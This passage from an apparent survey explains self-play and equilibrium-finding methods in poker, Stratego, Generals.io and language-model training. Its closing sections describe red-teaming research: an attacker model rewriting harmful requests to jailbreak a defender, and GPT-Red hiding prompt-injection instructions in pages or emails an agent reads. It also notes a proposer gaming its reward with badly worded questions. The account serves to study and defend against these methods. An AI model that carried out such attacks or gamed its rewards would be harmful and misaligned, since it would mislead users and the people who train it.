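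$$r(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} w(h)\,\bigl[u(h,a) - u(h,\sigma)\bigr]$$

The sum covers the possibilities $h$ that the player cannot tell apart, such as the different hands the opponent might hold. $w(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to $h$. $u(h,a)$ is the average result of taking action $a$ at $h$, and $u(h,\sigma)$ is the average result of the current strategy.

Suppose the first player always bets with a king and bets with a jack 20% of the time. The second player currently calls a bet half the time when holding the queen. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6.

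| First player's card | Weight | Result of calling | Result of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1/6 × 1 = 0.167 | −2 | −1 |
| Jack | 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.033 | +2 | −1 |
| Weighted total | | −0.267 | −0.200 |

The current strategy scores −0.233, halfway between the two totals. The regret is therefore −0.033 for calling and +0.033 for folding. If the cumulative regret for each action was 0.1 before this round, it is now 0.067 for calling and 0.133 for folding. The player next chooses actions in proportion to their cumulative regret, counting negative values as zero, and so calls a third of the time.

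If the first player's strategy stayed the same, two more updates would reduce calling to zero. The first player would then profit from bluffing more, which would make calling worthwhile again. As in fictitious play, the current strategies can cycle while their averages approach equilibrium.

Now suppose the first player never bets with a jack. In ordinary self-play, the second player would see no bluffs and could fold the queen to every bet without reducing their winnings. CFR still calculates what betting with the jack would earn. Because the second player folds too often, the first player's regret for not bluffing grows until they start to bluff, and then the second player's regret for folding grows. CFR therefore covers deviations automatically, much as Cui and Du's unilateral coverage requires a dataset to do. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods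 for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that minimising regret separately in each situation, with suitable weights, is enough to make the average strategies converge in a two-player zero-sum game.

Going through a whole game takes a great deal of computing. Limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about $10^{14}$ decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016) report in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that essentially solving it took more than 900 processor-years and produced a strategy that fills 11 terabytes. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of their chips, has over $10^{160}$ decision points, so developers have to simplify the game.

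### Bets missing from the simplified game

The usual simplification groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all of a player's chips. CFR solves this smaller game, and the program plays the solution in the real one. When an opponent bets an amount that isn't in the smaller game, the program treats it as one of the allowed sizes. CFR has covered every deviation within the smaller game, but not bets of other sizes.

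If a program folds half its hands to a pot-sized bet, a bluff of that size breaks even on average, because it wins the pot half the time and loses the same amount the other half. If the opponent bets only 40% of the pot and the program treats this as a pot-sized bet, the bluff still wins the pot half the time but loses only 0.4 pots when it fails, for an average profit of 0.3 pots.

Lisý and Bowling measured the damage with a method called local best response. It needs to know how often the program would take each action with each hand. It starts with equal probabilities for all the hands the program could hold and updates them after every action the program takes. It then compares its own options by assuming that nobody bets again after the program's next reply. If no bet is pending, the estimated value of betting $b$ into a pot of $P$ is

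$$f P + (1-f)\,\bigl[w(P+b) - (1-w)\,b\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $w$ is the probability of winning if it calls. This is a crude way to play poker, but it follows the rules, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win.

The table gives those winnings in big blinds per hand. Local best response only checked or called in the first two betting rounds, because it tended to bet too early when allowed to bet from the start.

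| Program | Two bet sizes (pot-sized and all chips) | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Program without card grouping | −0.54 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. The four competition programs would lose at least four times as much against their worst-case opponents. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Slumbot beat Act1 there, although Act1 was the least exploitable of the four in these tests.

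The last row isolates the effect of missing bet sizes, because that program distinguished every hand but included only the two bet sizes in the first column. A full best response limited to those sizes could win only 0.09 per hand against it, while local best response won 2.40 by using other sizes. For the competition programs, most of the loss came from grouping hands together, since local best response already won heavily with bet sizes those programs included.

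The −0.54 shows how weak a lower bound can be, since a full best response would have beaten the same program.

### Solving the rest of the game during play

A program can repair some of these gaps by working out a new strategy for the rest of the hand, called a subgame, once it knows the cards on the table and the bets so far. The strategy computed in advance is called the blueprint. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a coin game to show why solving a subgame is harder in poker than in chess.

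Only the first player sees how a fair coin lands. The first player can sell the coin, gaining 0.50 if it is heads and losing 0.50 if it is tails. Otherwise, the second player guesses how it landed, and the first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The second player does best by guessing heads 25% of the time. If the payoffs for selling were swapped, the second player would do best by guessing heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage would be the same.

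Suppose the blueprint has the first player keep the coin 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails. A kept coin is then heads 60% of the time. If the solver assumes that its opponent follows the blueprint, its best reply is to always guess heads. But the opponent may instead sell the coin whenever it lands heads and keep it whenever it lands tails. This is distribution shift again, because the solver has prepared for the mix of hands predicted by its model, and the opponent can play a different mix.

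| Second player's strategy | Most the first player can win on average |
|---|---|
| Blueprint: heads 50%, tails 25%, concede 25% | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solution: always heads | 0.75 |
| One safe solution: heads 62.5%, tails 37.5% | 0.375 |
| Optimal: heads 25%, tails 75% | 0 |

In its calculation, safe subgame solving lets the opponent choose, before the subgame begins, to take what its actual hand could earn against the blueprint instead, which here is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. The solver therefore has to find a strategy that gives the opponent no more than the corresponding amount with either coin. Guessing heads with any probability between 50% and 75% meets this condition. The opponent then cannot gain from the change by altering which coins it keeps. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states formally that a safe method does not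 raise exploitability above that of the blueprint. A safe strategy may still be bad if the blueprint is bad.

Brown and Sandholm improved on this by accounting for what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. A player who keeps a coin that landed heads has given up 0.50, so the solver can let that player win up to 0.50 without making it profitable to keep the coin, which allows the optimal strategy.

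Unsafe solving often works well. In a shortened form of hold'em with a very coarse blueprint, it reduced exploitability from 0.284 big blinds per hand to 0.066, more than the safe methods did. But with a much finer blueprint, it raised exploitability from 0.041 to 0.397, while Brown and Sandholm's safe method lowered it to 0.019.

They also tested the missing-bet problem in a game with three bet sizes. One player's blueprint left out the three-quarter-pot bet. Treating that bet as one of the known sizes gave an exploitability of 1.465. Solving a new subgame whenever the opponent made the bet reduced this to between 0.119 and 0.150, depending on the method.

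The safety guarantee does not strictly apply here, because the blueprint has no reply to the missing bet that could serve as a baseline. The solver has to estimate what the opponent could earn. Such estimates can be good even when the blueprint isn't. A simplified game 0.02% of the size of the original gave an estimate of 0.035 per hand for the second player's expected winnings, close to the true figure of 0.037, but the first player's strategy from the same simplified game could lose 0.112.

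Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used these techniques in January 2017 against four top specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. It followed a blueprint early in each hand, solved a subgame when play reached the third betting round, and solved another after every later bet by its opponent. It won by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. This margin measures its performance against those four players, not its exploitability, since the exploitability figures all come from smaller games.

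Between playing days, Libratus also added branches to its blueprint for bet sizes that its opponents had used but the blueprint lacked. This resembles DAgger, because Libratus directed the extra computation at situations that had come up in play. It also gave the players less time to exploit any gap they found, although it could not repair gaps that nobody had exposed yet.

### Adding a penalty to self-play

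Subgame solving normally has to consider every hand the players could hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, while Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identities of its 40 pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Some newer methods consider only a selection of the possibilities. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports using search during play to beat the world's best players of Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

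Another approach keeps ordinary self-play and adds penalties that stop it cycling. Magnetic mirror descent does this with the update

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ against the current opponent. The first penalty pulls the new policy towards a fixed policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which is often a policy that chooses actions at random. The second limits how far one update can move the policy, and a larger $\eta$ allows larger steps.

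Matching pennies shows how the pull stops cycling. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they don't. At equilibrium, both choose each side half the time. If both players update at once and start near equilibrium, each update multiplies their distance from it (measured in log-odds) by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

Without the pull, $\alpha$ is 0 and this is always more than 1, so the players spiral outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$, their distance grows by about 64% over 100 updates. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 makes it shrink by 77% instead. But the same pull is too weak when $\eta$ is 0.5, and the players spiral outwards again.

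The pull also distorts the result. Against a fixed opponent and with a random magnet, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to $\exp(q/\alpha)$. An action worth 1 less than its only alternative is still played 0.7% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.2, and 27% of the time when $\alpha$ is 1. Accordingly, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that their method approaches an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. Developers can get closer to an equilibrium of the original game by slowly reducing $\alpha$ or by moving the magnet.

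DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, changed the magnet during training. According to *Stratego Master*, a summary of the research, the agent trained for a fixed number of steps, made the resulting policy the new magnet, and repeated this until the magnet stopped changing.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\exp(q/\alpha)$ is the exp(value/0.2) rule from earlier examples, under which self-play almost never completed the five-move plan. Stopping the cycling does not by itself make long, unpromising plans common in the data. The convergence proofs also assume accurate values for every action, which a neural network may not have in positions that training rarely reaches.

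### Exact measurements in medium-sized games

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether ordinary policy-gradient methods would also work with enough randomness. They wrote programs to compute exact exploitability for five games, including versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable situations, far more than Leduc poker.

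One study used over 7,000 training runs to compare three policy-gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent and the Proximal Policy Optimization used for OpenAI Five, with specialised methods based on fictitious play, PSRO and CFR, and with DeepNash's algorithm. None of the specialised methods outperformed the three simpler ones. DeepNash's algorithm and the fictitious-play method sometimes came close, PSRO mostly did badly, and the neural version of CFR was never competitive.

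That last result shows how much worse CFR performs when it cannot traverse the whole game tree. The tested version collects its data with players that move at random, which makes it hard to cover the important lines of play.

The simpler methods used a larger entropy bonus than is usual when training a single agent. Forkel and colleagues found that a similar change helped separately trained Hanabi agents work together. Earlier comparisons may have made plain self-play look worse than it is by using too little randomness. However, each run lasted only 10 million steps, and four of the five games are fairly similar. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only one version of each specialised method, although PSRO in particular has many later versions.

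### Match results in Stratego and Generals.io

In larger games, the evidence is mostly wins and losses. DeepNash won 84% of its counted games against people on the Stratego site Gravon in April 2022 and reached the site's all-time top three. DeepMind (2022) described DeepNash's play as very hard to exploit and cited the ranking as evidence.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had little chance to exploit it. The players didn't know they were facing a program, or that it used a fixed strategy and would keep repeating any weakness. Most strong players had also left Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

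Sokota and colleagues gave their own agent, Ataraxos, a harder test by having Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, play it 20 times over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, and he received extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, he played 50 games against its network without search and lost 26 to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 more against the network with search and lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws, despite his experience of its style.

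Ataraxos uses a form of magnetic mirror descent in which both the pull and the step size start large and shrink during training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the pull too quickly, the agent improved rapidly at first but lost most of its randomness, stopped learning well and often became easy to exploit.

The same penalties matter in Ataraxos's search, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible moves with the network on both sides, and adjusts the policy according to the results. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty for moving away from the network's policy, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search overfitted to peculiarities of its own network that other opponents don't share.

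Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players build armies, see only the area around their territory and try to capture the opponent's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent only against the current copy of itself, with an entropy bonus and rewards only for winning or losing. They left out magnetic mirror descent's penalty on moving away from the previous policy, but limited the size of updates in another way. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

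Straka and colleagues deployed a network whose parameters were a running average over roughly the last thousand training rounds. From the 4,000th round on, this averaged network was always stronger than the latest one, by a mean of 65 rating points. They suspect that it retains some ability against opponents that the latest network no longer meets in training. Brown's and Robinson's results do not cover this method, because averaging parameters is different from averaging strategies.

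Neither project reports its agent's exploitability. Niemeijer's 120 games and the top Generals.io player's 256 are better evidence than single games against strangers, because a player who found a reliable trick could have repeated it. But these are few compared with the million or so games that the cyclic exploiter played in training, and many strong players used KataGo for years without noticing its weakness. Training an exploiter against a frozen copy of Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent would be a much stronger test.

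### Exploiting weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy is not designed to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper earns 0.25 per game, compared with 0 for the equilibrium strategy, but it has an exploitability of 1. Playing paper 20% of the time and the equilibrium mix otherwise earns 0.05, with an exploitability of 0.2.

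In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to make such adjustments by itself. The agent's network receives a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The agent trained against strong saved versions of itself, a wider range of past versions, and hand-written players with obvious faults, such as almost always raising or almost always folding.

In Leduc poker, the agent won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the faulty players from its training and 1.16 against others it had never trained against. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the same agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its profit therefore came from adapting to the opponent, and it could adapt to new opponents too.

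The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it had kept its basic strength. However, this test cannot show that the agent is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, but loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper.

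Adapting also creates a new way to attack the agent. An opponent could play badly for a while to draw it into a risky adjustment and then switch to the best reply to that adjustment. All but one of the faulty players in the tests kept to one strategy, and the exception switched every 50 hands regardless of what the agent was doing.

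## Self-play in language models

Most of the agents described so far started training with random parameters, so they had to learn almost everything from self-play. A language model has already been trained to predict a vast amount of human text that includes the rules of poker and many maths problems and styles of argument. Its coverage is therefore broad before self-play begins, and self-play can narrow it.

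The purpose of training is usually different too. Developers hope that self-play will improve a language model's reasoning, or its ability to refuse harmful requests, in situations that never came up in training, rather than its skill at a game such as noughts and crosses. Most tests of these methods therefore involve distribution shift by design.

Models can lose variety in their outputs without self-play. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) trained a model on school maths problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the entropy of its word choices fell from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 updates. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports a similar loss in models trained to imitate good moves in small board games. These models often lost more variety than their accuracy required, though training on several optimal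 moves per position helped.

### Playing text games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and a prompt specifies which side it is on. On each turn it reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move, which a program extracts and applies. The only reward is the final result, and the model learns from it by policy gradients.

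One side often has an advantage, so the method subtracts the average for that game and side from each result. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and did worse on reasoning tests.

The rules of the three games limit which situations can arise, and the model's own play determines which ones actually arise. After 400 updates of self-play, the average score of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B-Base across eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The same model reached 39.7% when it was trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

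Liu and colleagues also tested the model on games missing from its training. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception | Average with the three training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% | 18.7% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% | 57.6% |
| Self-play on three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 59.5% |

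The gains over the base model are large, but that model is a weak baseline. It won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while random play won 24.5%, so it may often have failed to give a legal move. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, gave most of the same improvement.

The results also depend heavily on the opponent. A model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, but 1.1% against the models trained only on poker or noughts and crosses.

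Training against one fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, worked less well than self-play. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its wider gains levelled off. Ananda Kumar's card-playing agents did benefit from outside opponents, but they faced a varied pool rather than a single one.

### Adding more games

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) widened the range of situations by having language models write new games. One model describes a game and another programs it inside a fixed template, which controls the rewards and hidden information. A model from a different family then independently programs a second version from the same description. If the two versions produce different results in any test match, the system discards the game. This process produced 26 new games.

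The smaller model first learned to imitate recordings of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing these games against itself. With the same number of recorded games, the smaller model averaged 59.1% on 13 reasoning tests when the recordings covered 4 families of games, and 63.5% when they covered 23. This is good evidence that the variety of games matters separately from the amount of data.

In the main comparison, imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5% to 62.5%. The same amount of data from SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6%, and non-game reasoning problems gave 60.8%. The model's own self-play then added 2.4 points. Across four models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points, so most of the total gain usually came from the teacher.

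Games were not always the best source of training data. Mistral-Nemo, an older model, scored 43.1% before training, 47.9% after imitation training on the new games, and 53.7% after training on the non-game problems. Training on SPIRAL's three games lowered its score slightly, to 42.7%.

### Inventing and solving tasks

A model can also invent its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. A computer runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a banned package or gives different outputs on repeated runs.

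The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running code settles whether the answer is correct. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a task, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right in one attempt out of eight, and 0.125 for one it gets right in seven out of eight. The proposer therefore gains most from tasks the solver can only just solve.

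The model can practise only tasks that can be written in Python as one of the three kinds of puzzle. Within those limits, coverage depends on which tasks the proposer generates. To encourage variety, theproposer's prompt includes several past tasks, with an instruction to produce something different.

Zhao and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter coding model on human-written problems that it had not trained on. Self-play raised its average score from 56.6% to 61.6% in coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% in maths. The mean of its two final scores was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. But the best maths-trained model scored higher in maths, at 45.8%, so training on the target subject still had an advantage.

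Further tests removed parts of the method, using a general-purpose model of the same size. The full method scored 38.4% in maths, compared with 36.0% when the proposer was left untrained, 33.1% without past tasks in the prompt, and 32.0% with only the output-prediction puzzles. Varied examples and puzzle types apparently mattered more than teaching the model to propose better tasks.

### Repetition in self-made questions

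Running code provides an outside check that most questions in ordinary language lack. R-Zero, a similar method for maths questions, has the solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. If $s$ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is $\min(s, 1-s)$, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

This creates a version of the shared blind spot described earlier. The proposer and solver start as the same model. If most of the solver's answers contain the same mistake, that mistake becomes the training target.

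The reward can also make the questions repetitive. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common at first, one earns a reward of 0.5 and the other 0.4, and each update multiplies a kind's relative frequency by exp(0.1 × reward). After 500 updates, the second kind makes up only 0.7% of the questions, although its reward is just 0.1 lower.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often R-Zero repeated questions by having GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. A four-billion-parameter model's average maths score peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, close to its starting score of 42.6%.

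The wording penalty missed much of the repetition because questions that look different can need the same method. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits, for example, may need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. Dineen and colleagues likewise found that measures of surface variety stayed flat while the questions became too easy. Most of the damage happened between the first and second rounds.

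Games may resist this kind of collapse better because their rules determine who wins. A Go player has to find strong moves to keep challenging an opponent. In R-Zero, a proposer can earn its reward with a badly worded question that makes the solver's answers disagree, and nothing in the method distinguishes such a question from a hard one.

### Remedies for lost variety

R-Diverse adds a memory of all earlier valid questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares the questions' solution methods instead of their wording, by first having another model turn each question into a program that solves it. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training so that the solver can still answer them.

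With these changes, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53% over training, and the maths score kept rising for five rounds, to 52.6%. Removing the whole memory component reduced the final score to 49.6%, removing the comparison of methods reduced it to 50.5%, and removing only the old questions reduced it to 51.2%.

Dineen and colleagues tried a simpler method, vocabulary dropout, which blocks a random selection of words and word fragments each time the proposer writes a batch of questions, so the proposer can't keep reusing the same phrases. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised an eight-billion-parameter solver's average maths score from 39.4% to 43.8%. For a four-billion-parameter model, the same setting lowered the score from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it slightly, to 39.3%.

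To check whether the questions themselves had improved, the researchers kept only those whose answers another model confirmed and trained a new model on them. This model scored 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for one trained on the ordinary method's questions. But more varied questions didn't make the proposer's answers reliable. By the last round, only about 32% to 39% of them were correct, with or without dropout.

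Outside information can also direct the proposer. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes a system for training models to use software tools. Asking the proposer only for "diverse" tasks still produced a few repeated patterns, so the developers specify each task's subject, type of context and number of tools, drawn from a distribution they choose. Dineen and colleagues mention two other approaches: R-Few, which adds a little human supervision, and SPICE, which bases its questions on retrieved documents.

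These remedies are harder to apply in areas where even a task's difficulty is unclear. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a proposer there tends to favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect things like subtle metaphors and rare logical paradoxes.

### Training an attacker and a defender

Self-play can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, keeping its intent. The defender answers, and a separate judge model classifies the request and the answer. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. If only harmful answers counted, the defender could win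 by refusing everything.

The researchers prove that at equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt would be safe. In the idealised game, the defender can always refuse and score 0, so the value of the game to the defender is at least 0. If any prompt gave the defender less than 0, the attacker would switch to it. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, and training is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

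In practice, 26,000 starting requests, half of them harmful, limit the range of attacks. The judge limits it too, since an attack that the judge fails to recognise earns nothing. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter model. Both training methods also used ordinary examples to preserve the model's conversational ability:

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
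|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better on three of the four tests. Its largest advantage was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting requests for training, so this test is less independent of the training data than the others.

Attacks that adapt to the defender were a harder test. A method that revises a single request succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% against the original model. A method that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The training game had only one exchange, which may explain the smaller relative improvement.

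Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. The Go exploiters' attacks narrowed in the same way when they trained against a frozen KataGo.

*GPT-Red* describes a much larger version at OpenAI, aimed mainly at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email. The attacker could change only one such source, or a few unimportant files, and could test its attempts on the defender first. The attacks stayed varied because the attackers faced many defenders and learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

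In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so there was little sign of cycling.

### How far the lesson of board games carries over

The strongest evidence against a simple comparison with board games is that language models' self-play training transfers well to other tasks. SPIRAL's models got better at maths after playing three tiny games, whereas KataGo's 9×9 specialist could no longer evaluate positions even on other board sizes. Self-play most likely taught the language models to make better use of what they had already learned from text. Their training was also short, which left less time for forgetting. R-Zero's decline shows that a few more rounds can undo the gains.

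The feedback loop also occurs in language models, since a proposer that favours one kind of question produces more data about it. Similar remedies help in both cases, including keeping old data, training against varied opponents and choosing some situations from outside the self-play loop.

Most of these tests measure average performance, which was also excellent for KataGo before anyone trained an exploiter. The choice of opponent matters. *TextCraft* (2026) reports that a weak model could beat mid-ranked models in a strategy game by using written advice that a stronger model had drawn from its past games. With the same advice, the weak model almost never beat Claude Opus, which adapts to its opponent.

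*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured exploitability more directly in a version of matching pennies. For each of six recent models, the study used half of the model's choices to pick the best reply and the other half to test it. The reply earned 16% to 56% more than the equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomiser, the gain fell to 14% or less, and for one model it disappeared. The study tested general-purpose models, not self-play training, but it shows that broad knowledge of human text doesn't by itself make a player hard to exploit.

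OpenAI's results can be interpreted either way. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and up to 89% in some. In a separate exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is far better than KataGo did against new exploiters, even though GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to the model's responses.

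However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Adding rings to KataGo's training also stopped the original exploiter, but not new ones trained against the updated network. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to freeze it and keep training GPT-Red against it.
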